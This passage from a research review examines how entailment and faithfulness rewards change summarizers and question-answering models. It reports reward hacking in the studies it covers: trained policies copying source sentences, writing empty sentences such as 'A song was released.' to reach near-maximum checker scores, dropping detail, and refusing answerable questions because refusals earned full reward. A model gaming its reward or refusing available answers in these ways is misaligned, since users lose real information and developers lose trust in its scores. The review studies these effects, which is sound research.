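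In 2026, Ye and colleagues used DPO to train four models, ranging from BART, with 406 million parameters, to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The labels came from the entailment scorer SummaC-Conv and from SBERTScore, which measures the similarity of sentence representations. They discarded the pairs on which the two scorers disagreed, which made up 27% to 37% of the total, depending on the model and dataset.

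They evaluated the results with AlignScore, which they had not used to choose the pairs. AlignScore rose for all four models on both XSum and TL;DR, while ROUGE-L, which measures similarity to the reference summary, fell in all eight cases. The weakest models changed most. BART on XSum went from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore and from 36.4 to 33.9 on ROUGE-L, while the DeepSeek model gained only 0.7 on AlignScore and lost 0.8 on ROUGE-L.

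GPT-4o-mini then compared the summaries for overall quality, including informativeness. In seven of the eight cases, it preferred the starting model's summaries more often than the trained model's. Ye and colleagues concluded from its stated reasons that the trained models leave out details, some of them unnecessary, to reduce the risk of error. A language model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence, but this conclusion is consistent with the shorter summaries in the reinforcement learning experiments.

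This design probably makes the model less likely to drift toward copying. The two summaries in a pair usually differ by only a few words, because the same model generates both, using similar methods for choosing likely text. Such pairs can teach a model to avoid a wrong name, but they rarely contrast a copied sentence with a paraphrased one. Ye and colleagues had also tried using the scores directly as rewards, but the summarizer often lost abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting) unless both it and the scorer were large.

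Two other recent studies measure copying but don't train on entailment, so they don't show what a policy does when entailment is the reward. *BLooP* (2026) makes a language model more likely to choose word pairs from the source as it writes. On CNN/Daily Mail, this improved a Llama model's faithfulness, but of the word pairs found in the reference summaries and not in the source, the share that the model reproduced fell from 3.5% to 1.5%. *SCURank* (2026) trains small summarizers on the output of several large language models. Training on more varied output lowered coverage and density, two measures of copying, although the small models still copied more than the large models or people did.

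### A reward that increased new wording

Pasunuru and Bansal found the opposite of a drift toward copying. They measured the percentage of word runs in the summary that do not occur in the CNN/Daily Mail article:

| Training | New 2-word runs | New 3-word runs | New 4-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 2.23% | 5.58% | 8.81% |
| ROUGE reward | 2.69% | 6.57% | 10.23% |
| Entailment reward | 2.63% | 6.56% | 10.26% |

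The increase is statistically significant, and they suggest that an entailment reward encourages a summarizer to rewrite a text into something that follows from it. But the ROUGE reward, which involves no entailment, had the same effect. The summaries probably became slightly less extractive because of something the two training runs shared, such as reinforcement learning itself or the use of references in the reward.

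The choice of premise matters even more. This experiment uses the *reference* as the premise, so a sentence copied from the article earns no reward unless the reference supports it. The references in this dataset often rearrange the article's words, so a summarizer that moves toward them will copy a little less. The experiment therefore hardly tests the argument that copying increases the reward, which applies when the source is the premise.

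Copying also had little room to increase. The summarizer has a built-in mechanism for copying words from the article, and 91% of its four-word sequences already came from the article before reinforcement learning began. Training also optimized the entailment score only weakly. The average score rose from 27.2% to 29.0%, and training with the ROUGE reward alone raised it to 28.2%.

Pasunuru and Bansal had anticipated the problem of omission. They noticed that very short sentences could get misleadingly high entailment scores, so they multiplied the reward by the summary's length divided by the reference's length. A summary half as long as its reference gets half the reward. The factor has no upper limit, so a summary longer than its reference gets more than its entailment score. Because they used this factor, their results don't show whether an entailment reward without it would have shortened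 the summaries.

### Rewards from human preferences

Heavy copying did occur in an earlier experiment with a different reward. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write summaries that people would choose over others. The reward model learned from 60,000 human judgments. Some policies started from the pretrained language model and others from a version fine-tuned on reference summaries:

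| Starting model | Whole sentences copied, TL;DR | Whole sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Fine-tuned on references | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The policies that copied almost everything were far more accurate, by the researchers' count, than the policies that paraphrased, and the labelers preferred them. Their copying was selective. On TL;DR, the policy copied the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with a greeting or a word like "so".

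Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Some labelers may also have checked for copying because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is right. If the first explanation is right, the human judgments worked much like an entailment reward, even though the experiment used no entailment scorer.

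In the table, a policy trained with the same kind of reward copied 71% or 6% of its sentences, depending on where it started. Roit and colleagues always started RLEF from a supervised model, which on XSum rarely copied more than a word at a time. The low density of RLEF's summaries may be due as much to this starting point as to the reward.

Rewards from human preferences don't always lead to so much copying. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers more closely and started from supervised models. Their policy has lower density than the supervised T5 model on both datasets in Roit and colleagues' comparison, although the two belong to different model families.

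The more consistent effect of preference rewards is longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains about a third of their largest policy's advantage over supervised learning. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on TL;DR preferences with a very light KL penalty, its summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the post. The longest copied string therefore took up about the same share of the summary as before.

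Rewards for covering the right content can also make summaries longer. In early trials for *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, summaries grew to as much as five times the target length, so the researchers added a reward for staying close to the target.

This contrast strengthens the case that entailment rewards cause omission. On TL;DR, the entailment reward made summaries slightly shorter while preference rewards made them much longer, so reinforcement learning doesn't shorten summaries in general, and the dataset can't explain the difference. Summaries also got shorter with different scorers and policies, most of all in one of Roit and colleagues' smaller models, whose summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Some of the lost text was invented, so the summaries lost less useful information than the drop in length suggests.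 But omission is still the best-supported side effect in these experiments, and the evidence for increased copying is slight.

That result may not carry over to longer texts. XSum's source texts omit the article's introductory sentence, which would be the one most worth copying. Training can also reinforce only what a model already writes occasionally, and a model fine-tuned on XSum almost never copies a sentence. The models that Pham and colleagues trained to give longer answers already copied some sentences before training, and the same kind of reward led them to copy heavily.

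## Training experiments on longer answers

The clearest case of drift toward copying comes from Pham and colleagues, whose models answer questions from retrieved passages. Unlike in summarization, a question determines which part of the source is relevant, so one sentence from the passages may answer it completely. The model can also decline to answer, which a summarizer normally can't. But the reward creates the same incentive as an entailment reward for summaries, because it depends only on whether the source supports what the model writes.

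Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B were trained on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, with three to five passages per question. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that the checker, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, accepted. The test questions came from those two datasets and from ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which were not used in training. The models were prompted to answer in their own words, to use only what the passages state, and to say so if the passages don't contain the answer. Copying therefore went against the instructions, and declining to answer was sometimes correct.

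The results use these measures:

- Copy share is the percentage of an answer's words that lie in verbatim matches of at least five words.
- Vacuous share is the percentage of supported self-written sentences that the checker would also accept with only the question as the premise.
- A refusal is an answer in which every sentence declines to answer.
- Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer.

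### A policy that almost stops writing

On ASQA, the results were as follows (all in percent except length):

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous | Refusals | Answers with no self-written sentence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 15.4 | 45.5 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 27.6 |
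| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 37.2 | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9 | 59.7 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 24.7 | 43.8 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 87.3 | 45.5 | 24.0 | 25.8 | 7.0 | 47.9 | 35.2 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 99.8 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

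GRPO without a KL penalty brought Qwen3.5-9B's reward close to the maximum. The model's answers became shorter within the first quarter of training, and its copy share passed 70% by the midpoint. At the end of training, four in five answers consisted entirely of copied sentences.

Multiplying answer length by copy share gives rough word counts. Before training, an average answer had about 29 copied words and 45 others. Afterwards, it had about 10 copied words and 4 others. The policy copied fewer words in total but cut almost all of its own wording, so the answers show severe omission as well as copying.

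Exact match fell by about two fifths, while answer length fell by four fifths. The policy must therefore have been fairly good at picking relevant sentences to copy. Even so, the shorter answers left out a lot of the information in the longer ones.

Under the same training, Llama-3.1-8B's copy share instead fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, and the model settled on empty sentences such as "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned a reward of 99.8% and almost never contained a reference answer. Before training, the checker had rejected 5.8% of the sentences this model copied on ASQA. At that rate, an answer made only of copied sentences would earn about 94%, less than the empty sentences earned.

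Pham and colleagues report plain GRPO for only these two models, with one run each. One run led to heavy copying and the other to vague answers. Both support the view that models can easily satisfy the reward through shortcuts, but they don't show that copying is the usual shortcut.

### What the penalties changed

The KL penalty kept Qwen3.5-9B's copy share on ASQA almost where it started, but refusals more than doubled and answers became 18% shorter. Averaged over all five datasets, training with the KL penalty changed the four models like this:

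| Model | Copy share | Words per answer | Refusals | Self-written sentences with errors | Supported self-written sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 → 27.2% | 97 → 83 | 4.9 → 23.3% | 4.7 → 3.9% | 2.17 → 2.03 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 → 22.7% | 104 → 59 | 5.3 → 43.9% | 7.0 → 3.1% | 2.16 → 1.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 → 41.3% | 50 → 49 | 4.7 → 4.0% | 17.9 → 12.5% | 1.06 → 1.10 |
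| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 49.4% | 53 → 51 | 4.3 → 3.2% | 24.9 → 16.7% | 0.93 → 0.89 |

The Qwen models refused more, while the Llama models copied more. For the error rates, a separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged each self-written sentence against the passages. The last column comes from a checker that was not used in training.

The ordinary reward worked best on Llama-3.1-8B. The sentences the model wrote itself contained about 30% fewer errors, its answers stayed the same length, and its copy share rose by only three points. This result is hard to call reward hacking in the same sense as the run that produced "A song was released."

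Pham and colleagues count a rise of more than three points in refusals as a shortcut. This seems too strict, because many of the refusals were correct. The judge found that 79% of the refusals after training with the KL penalty were for questions the passages didn't answer. On ELI5, where Qwen3.5-9B refused 46% of the time, the passages contained the answer to only 248 of the 1,000 questions.

Still, the answers did not get better overall. Two language models compared whole answers, with instructions to treat a refusal as correct when the passages lacked the answer. The KL-penalized policies won about 43.5% of comparisons with the untrained models across all models and datasets, with ties counted as half a win.

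The copy penalty did more damage on Qwen3.5-9B. It changed the reward to

R(y) − λ · c(y)

where c(y) is the answer's copy share. For this model, λ was 0.071, the gap between the checker's acceptance rates for copied and self-written sentences on the training questions. The penalty was meant to remove just the advantage of copying. The policy copied much less, but it refused 64.5% of the ASQA questions, although the judge found the answer in the passages for 70% of them. It must therefore have refused at least a third of all the questions when the answer was available.

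Refusals copy nothing, and the checker must have accepted most of them. The average reward was 92%, and it could not have exceeded about 36% if the checker had rejected every refusal. A standard sentence saying that the passages don't contain the answer therefore earned close to the full reward on any question.

On the Llama models, the copy penalty mostly made answers shorter, and refusals rose to only about 7%. The larger model also wrote 1.41 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 1.06, and the smaller model wrote 1.23, up from 0.93. But exact match on ASQA fell by 7 to 9 points, so the extra sentences didn't make up for the information the answers lost.

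### Preference pairs that copy equally

In the DPO pairs, the answer with the higher share of accepted sentences often copied more, so the rise in copy share from 38.8% to 53.4% is unsurprising. In a second run, Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose copy shares differed by at most two percentage points and whose lengths differed by at most one sentence. The copy share still rose, to 44.9%.

Matching the pairs removed slightly more than half of the increase. The rest may come from differences that the five-word rule misses, since the checker is also more likely to accept self-written sentences that are closer to the source.

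The matched run also suggests that the nearly identical summary pairs of Ye and colleagues may limit the drift toward copying without preventing it.

### Which sentences training reinforces

GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. To see what this does, Pham and colleagues took answers from the four untrained models and worked out which way GRPO would move each sentence. They sorted the self-written sentences into vacuous ones, unsupported ones, and "grounded" ones, which the passages support and the question alone does not:

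| Kind of sentence | Number | More probable | Less probable | No change | More probable, among those that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 38,106 | 36.3% | 14.1% | 49.6% | 72.0% |
| Grounded | 72,765 | 50.1% | 16.3% | 33.6% | 75.5% |
| Vacuous | 21,344 | 40.9% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 58.8% |
| Unsupported | 18,011 | 19.7% | 75.7% | 4.6% | 20.7% |

GRPO separates unsupported sentences from the rest quite well, but it hardly distinguishes copied sentences from grounded ones. It even slightly favors the grounded ones, so these figures may not seem to explain a drift toward copying.

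This happens because training discourages self-written sentences more often than copied ones. Among sentences whose probability GRPO changes, it raises the probability of about 61% of the self-written ones (all three kinds combined) and 72% of the copied ones. A policy that can't yet distinguish which of its own sentences are safe can increase its reward by writing fewer of them. The table shows only the direction of each change, not its size, and covers only the start of training, before the policy's behavior shifts.

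Giving each sentence its own advantage does not stop the drift toward copying. Pham and colleagues trained policies this way with the usual KL penalty, and these policies copied more than the untrained models in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 3.8 points. However, they refused much less often than policies trained with whole-answer advantages. For example, Qwen3.5-4B refused 4% of the time instead of 44%. More precise credit therefore seems to help with refusals, but copied sentences still receive full credit. Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit, which gives no credit to copied or vacuous sentences.

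### Related rewards

Other studies of faithfulness and factuality rewards report similar problems, though none directly repeats this experiment. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 synthetic questions. The model had to find a short answer in a given text and was rewarded if its answer matched the correct one.

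The model then copied phrases from the source even when the task called for full sentences. On three longer tasks, including XSum summarization, the average quality rating from GPT-4o fell from 64.3 to 23.5. When Si and colleagues also rewarded a longer answer, the rating rose to 79.7. These results provide little evidence about entailment rewards, because a reward for short answers taken from a text directly teaches a model to extract phrases. They do show that a habit of copying learned on questions can carry over to summarization.

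In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) train a model to write research reports with citations. During training, a language model compares answers and writes new grading criteria. As an example of what these criteria can penalize, they mention copying retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims. This example suggests that developers expect the problem, but it doesn't measure how common copying is.

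Long and colleagues deliberately trained their model to copy. With only 365 training examples, they improved its results by 12.2% to 24.5% on FaithEval, a test that includes passages contradicting what a model already knows. A reward that unintentionally favors copying may also teach it quickly.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions without passages to copy from. They report that rewarding only factual precision can make answers much shorter. But in their comparison of rewards, training on precision alone raised the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0 and reduced unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.1.

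The reward formula may explain this. The reward was F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims, T is the total number of claims, and the 1 prevents division by zero. An answer with a single correct claim gets 1/2, while an answer with nine gets 9/10, so the formula encourages longer answers when most claims are correct.

Even so, in comparisons judged by a language model, this policy's answers beat the original model's only 43.5% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to less relevant facts. In an early run, a model's answer about the lawyer Leon Wildes stated that he practiced immigration law and then listed facts about that field. A policy with no source to copy can still raise its precision by shifting to a subject on which its claims are more often correct.

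### Why short summaries gave a different result

Roit and colleagues' XSum policies mostly left things out, while Qwen3.5-9B copied heavily. At least four differences between the experiments, including length, could explain this.

The first is the KL penalty. Roit and colleagues always used one, but the run with heavy copying had none. With the penalty, Qwen3.5-9B's answers on ASQA became 18% shorter and its copy share barely changed. On XSum, summaries also became 18% shorter with little extra copying. The two penalties are not on the same scale, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the similar results suggest that some of the apparent difference between short and long texts comes from whether training used a penalty.

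The models also differed in how much they copied to begin with. A summarizer fine-tuned on XSum almost never copies a sentence, but more than a third of the words in Qwen3.5-9B's answers were already in long verbatim matches, so GRPO had a lot of copying to reinforce.

A model can shift toward copying more gradually when its summaries have several sentences. A one-sentence summarizer has to replace its whole summary at once, while a model that writes four sentences can replace one with a copied sentence and keep the other three. If the reward is based on the share of accepted sentences, it rises a little with each replacement. The model can also delete the sentence most likely to be rejected and still have an answer. Copying raises a whole-summary reward too, so the problem doesn't depend on scoring by sentence, but sentence-level scoring rewards these small steps more reliably.

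Finally, the sources differ in what a model can copy from them. XSum articles average 430 words and their summaries 23, according to Ye and colleagues. Few sentences in an article cover all of it, and the dataset's designers removed the opening sentence, which would do so best. Retrieved passages, however, are selected because they seem relevant to the question, and one sentence may be enough to answer it.

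A current instruction-tuned model that writes summaries of several sentences is closer to the model in Pham and colleagues' experiment than to XSum summarizers, both in summary length and in how it writes before training. Refusals would mostly disappear as a shortcut, but vague sentences would remain. Whether such a summarizer would copy heavily probably depends on the KL penalty and on how many source sentences would work as part of a summary.

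ClapNQ, which gives the model a single passage, is the closest of the five datasets to summarizing one document. On ClapNQ, training with the KL penalty barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's copy share, length or refusal rate. Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate rose from 3% to 23%, and Llama-3.2-3B's copy share rose from 46% to 55%. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may account for some of the differences between models. The gap between copied and self-written sentences was smaller in the larger model of each family, so the pull toward copying could be weaker in models much larger than 9 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

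## What human readers say about the results

A higher entailment score is useful only if readers also find the summaries more faithful and still learn what they wanted to know. Roit and colleagues tested this by having people rate XSum summaries from several systems. Two studies of answers with citations, neither of which involved training on entailment, also examined how useful readers find copied wording and how easily they can check it.

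### Ratings of 100 summaries per system

The 11 raters were native English speakers who had completed a short training round. Three of them judged each summary by answering four yes-or-no questions:

- Comprehension: is every part of the summary understandable?
- Attribution: does the article support everything in it?
- Salience: does it capture a main idea of the article?
- Conciseness: does it avoid details that aren't central?

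The raters had to answer no for any slight deviation. The percentages of yes answers were:

| Summaries | Comprehension | Attribution | Salience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 11B | 99.0 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 |
| Filtered, 11B | 96.3 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RLEF, stronger penalty, 11B | 98.0 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 |
| RLEF, light penalty, 11B | 98.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 |
| RLEF, stronger penalty, 220M | 96.0 | 38.3 | 64.3 | 44.3 |
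| CLIFF | 99.3 | 28.3 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| XSum references | 99.3 | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 |

Readers found the summaries more faithful after training. With the light penalty, attribution doubled and the summaries stayed just as understandable, but readers still answered "no" more than 40% of the time when asked whether a summary was attributable to its source.

Roit and colleagues give margins of error of about 5 points for attribution. They treat the 300 answers per system as independent, but the three answers about each summary tend to agree. If each summary counted only once, the margins would be 8 to 10 points. The light policy's 29-point gain would still be clear, but the stronger penalty's 12-point gain would be less certain.

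All three raters agreed about attribution for 60% of the summaries. If they had answered independently at the rates in the table, they would have agreed on about 35%. They therefore shared a standard but applied it differently in many cases.

### Raters are stricter than the scorer

The entailment scorer accepted far more summaries than people did:

| Summaries (11B models) | Scorer accepts | Raters accept | Scorer's gain over supervised | Raters' gain over supervised |
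|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | | |
| Filtered | 74.5% | 31.3% | 10.6 | 4.0 |
| RLEF, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 19.2 | 11.7 |
| RLEF, light penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 30.7 | 29.3 |

The scorer's figure and the raters' figure rose by almost the same amount, which is good evidence that the reward led to a real improvement in faithfulness. If the light policy had mainly learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, the scorer's figure would have risen much more than the raters'. The similar gains don't make the scorer's percentages accurate. At least 38% of the light policy's summaries would pass the scorer and fail with a typical rater, about the same as the 37% for the supervised model.

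With the stronger penalty, the gain measured by human raters is only about 60% of the gain measured by the scorer. A larger gap under the lighter penalty would be less surprising, because that policy has more freedom to exploit the scorer. With 100 articles, chance could explain much of the difference.

Length may also matter. Raters reject a summary for a single unsupported detail, even one the scorer does not penalize. The light policy's summaries are shorter, so they are likely to contain fewer such details. Leaving things out can remove errors that the scorer never detected, which raises the raters' figure more than the scorer's.

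### The errors that remained

By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the light policy's 100 summaries unsupported. Roit and colleagues sorted the errors using the phrases the raters had marked as unsupported. In 28 summaries the error was local, mostly an added name, number, place or job title. Five summaries contradicted the article, five contained major inventions, and one is unaccounted for.

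One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. He was the US ambassador to Ireland, but a reader couldn't have learned that from the article.

The scorer had accepted most of the 28 summaries with local additions. Roit and colleagues suggest that its background knowledge may be responsible. A scorer built from a large language model may accept a statement because the model learned that fact in pretraining, even if the premise doesn't contain it. The summarizer may well have learned the same facts, since both models are versions of T5.

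The scorer might instead miss small details. One could separate the two explanations by giving O'Malley a false job title. A scorer that relies on memory should reject it, while one that misses small details should accept it. Roit and colleagues don't report such a test or say how many of the 28 additions were true.

Under either explanation, summaries with these errors already receive a high reward. The scorer rejects only about 5% of this policy's summaries, so if the rated sample is typical, it accepted at least 33 or 34 of the 39 that people rejected. More training on the same reward would therefore do little to correct most of the remaining errors, except by making the summaries even shorter.

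### Would raters notice missing content?

The rise in salience from 61.6% to 78.0% does not rule out omission, because readers judged only whether a summary captured *a* main idea. A summary can leave out a place, a time or a cause, as many of those that Roit and colleagues examined during training did, and still meet that standard.

Unsupported content also affects the salience ratings. The instructions let raters answer yes for salience if a summary got minor details wrong, but told them to answer no if errors in key details hid the main idea. Removing such errors therefore raises salience even if the summary conveys nothing new. Raters may also think better of an accurate summary in general, although they didn't treat salience and attribution as the same question. For the light policy, at least 21% of the ratings were yes for salience and no for attribution.

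The XSum references support this explanation. A journalist wrote each one to introduce the article, yet raters answered yes on salience only 62.6% of the time. So many introductions are unlikely to have missed the point. Raters may have marked them down for facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention, or the article may seem to be about something slightly different without its first sentence. If raters were penalizing unsupported facts, part of the policy's gain in salience is the same improvement that attribution already measures.

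The conciseness question favors leaving out detail. "The council closed Mill Bridge" would probably get four yes answers. Adding that engineers had found cracks couldn't improve that result, and adding the cost of repairs might change the conciseness answer to no. "There is a problem with a bridge" would probably fail on salience, so the questions can detect extreme vagueness but not a moderate loss of detail.

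A side-by-side comparison would be a better test. Dreyer and colleagues asked annotators which of two summaries was more informative, and Roit and colleagues could have asked the same about summaries from before and after training. Ye and colleagues used a language model to compare their summaries from before and after training, and it usually picked the earlier ones. No people took part in that comparison, but the result is a reason not to take the salience ratings as proof that nothing important was lost.

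The dataset used for the human ratings also makes success easier. The supervised model learned to imitate references that scored lower than every system on attribution and conciseness, so a policy can beat it by avoiding the faults it learned from them. Roit and colleagues report only automatic measures for TL;DR and CNN/Daily Mail, where the initial summaries were mostly supported and copied more. Their human ratings therefore cover the dataset where the summaries needed the most correction and the policy had the least opportunity to copy.

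### Checking quotations and paraphrases

Copying may have advantages for readers that ratings of summaries don't capture. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, compared cited answers that stay close to their sources with answers that depart from them. They had GPT-4 answer questions using marked quotations, then rewrite each answer in three ways:

- The paraphrased version conveys the same information as the quotations in other words.
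- The entailed version may also drop information and draw conclusions, but the quotations must still entail every sentence.
- The abstractive version may add claims of its own.

An entailment reward favors the second of these. All four versions start from the same quotations, so differences between them come mainly from the rewriting. Thirty-one annotators judged answers to 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, medical questions and requests for explanations a third-grader could understand.

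| Version | Words per answer | Sentences their citations don't fully support | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 33 | 14.8% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 38 | 23.8% | 1.75 |

About two thirds of the failures in quoted answers were sentences with no citation, which a reader can spot immediately. Sentences that had citations but claimed more than those citations supported made up 3% of the quoted answers and 12% of the entailed ones.

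Quotations were also quicker to check. Worledge and colleagues timed annotators as they decided whether the citations supported everything in a sentence. Paraphrasing the quotations increased this time by more than 40%. The time also rose with rewriting when they counted only fully supported sentences, so errors alone don't explain the difference. Entailed answers had far fewer words than quoted ones, but checking a whole answer still took at least about as long.

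Annotators found the rewritten answers more useful. Of the quoted answers rated below the top score for usefulness, 65% got the top score when paraphrased and 90% in the entailed version. A common complaint about quotations was that they were long-winded. Other complaints depended on the question. For a question about whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer included each director's nationality but not the answer "no". A quoted explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader included the words "bicameral" and "synodical".

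Quotations can also mislead when taken out of context, though annotators found this in only three of 1,383 citations. In one, a quoted statement about property rights in India was an answer option in a multiple-choice question.

These results favor *marked* quotations. The instructions told annotators they could trust quoted text to be word for word, so they only had to check the context. A policy that copies because of an entailment reward gets no reward for adding quotation marks. Readers of its summaries get the length and unsuitable style of quoted text but have to check the copied sentences like any others.

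Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for uses such as helping lawyers find relevant passages, where the source is already in a suitable form and errors have serious consequences. For simplifying medical records, they recommend the paraphrased or entailed version. Most summarization is closer to the second case.

### Copying in generative search

Earlier evidence comes from commercial search engines that write answers with citations. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 annotators judge answers from four of these, using 1,450 queries. The results include citation precision, ratings of usefulness from 1 to 5, and BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with the passage that supports it:

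| Search engine | Citation precision | Usefulness | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Citation precision has a correlation of −0.96 with usefulness and 0.80 with BLEU. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both, since copied text nearly always matches its citation but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurately cited but of little use as an answer.

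The example is convincing, but the correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only four systems. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between precision and copying becomes negative. The usefulness ratings also differ by less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the systems differ in many ways besides how much they copy.

Worledge and colleagues' experiment, which controls for the sources, suggests that rewriting needn't make citations much less accurate. In all their GPT-4 versions based on quotations, 95% to 100% of the citations supported at least part of the sentence they were attached to. The researchers attribute this to choosing the supporting passages before writing the answer. A system that looks for citations afterwards can easily find a passage on the same topic that doesn't support the claim.

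### Training models to copy

Long and colleagues make the strongest case for copying. They studied how six models answered the 839 questions in one part of RAGTruth and found that human annotators marked fewer errors in answers from the models that copied more. They compared whole models, but the sentence-level labels that Pham and colleagues analyzed show the same pattern. Copying also protects against errors like the one in the ambassador example, because a copied sentence can't add a job title from the model's memory.

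Their training is meant to address this problem. After using DPO to make a model copy more, they compare the words it favors with and without the source and conclude that training mainly makes the model rely less on memorized knowledge. On FaithEval's false passages, the trained models choose the passage's answer 89% to 93% of the time.

Copying may not fully explain this result. When a training question has a known answer, Long and colleagues add the correct answer to the preferred response and wrong answers to the other high-copying responses, so the model also learns directly to choose the answer in the passage. Also, 241 of the 365 training examples come from FaithEval, although the test uses different ones. Their version of Llama-3-8B beats the best competing method on FaithEval by 12.6 points. On ConFiQA, which they didn't use for training, it beats the best competing method that also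 hadn't trained on that dataset by 5 to 9 points.

Their evidence about readers is also indirect. Automatic scorers rated faithfulness, a language model compared the answers for hallucinations, and GPT-2 measured fluency by how predictable the text was. Faithfulness scorers tend to favor copied text, so these results can't show that people find the answers more useful. The least strict method gave the best balance. In that method, one model writes an answer and another critiques its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency over several rounds.

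Copying helps most when the source states the answer outright. Training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on medical questions where experts had readily agreed on what the source showed, but barely improved it where they had first disagreed. Long and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy will repeat its source's mistakes. FaithEval counts such repeated mistakes as correct, because it scores answers by whether they follow the passage, even when the passage is false.

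## Keeping the policy close to the supervised model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if the only goal is to maximize a reward, even a perfect one, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring text, or on several if they tie. With an entailment reward, that text could be a copied sentence or an empty one. RLEF's main protection against this is the KL penalty.

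### The best policy for a given penalty

With the penalty, the best policy is a spread of probabilities over many summaries, and the RLEF formula determines it exactly. For a given source, write e(y) for the probability of entailment that the scorer gives to summary y. Averaged over the policy's summaries, the total reward is

J = Σ π(y) [(1 − α) log e(y) + α log (π_SL(y) / π(y))]

Setting k = (1 − α)/α and moving α outside the sum gives

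J = α Σ π(y) log [π_SL(y) · e(y)^k / π(y)]

The products π_SL(y) · e(y)^k do not add up to 1, so call their sum Z and define

π*(y) = π_SL(y) · e(y)^k / Z

Then J = α log Z − α KL(π, π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so J is highest at π = π*. Korbak and colleagues give the result for any reward, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains a short proof.

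The exponent k is 9 for α = 0.1 and 4 for α = 0.2. In principle, one could sample from π* without any training by drawing a summary from the supervised model, running k independent trials that each succeed with probability e(y), and keeping the summary only if all of them succeed. At α = 0.5 there is one trial, which amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating with the supervised model as the prior and the scorer's probability as the evidence, while at α = 0.1 the same evidence is counted nine times.

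### A detailed summary against a short one

Suppose the scorer gives 0.6 to a detailed summary of the Mill Bridge item and 0.9 to "Mill Bridge has closed", and the supervised model is ten times as likely to write the detailed one. At α = 0.1, the detailed summary survives nine trials with probability 0.6⁹ = 0.010 and the short one with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Considering only these two summaries, the best policies are:

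| α | Exponent k | Short relative to detailed | Share of short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.84 | 79% |

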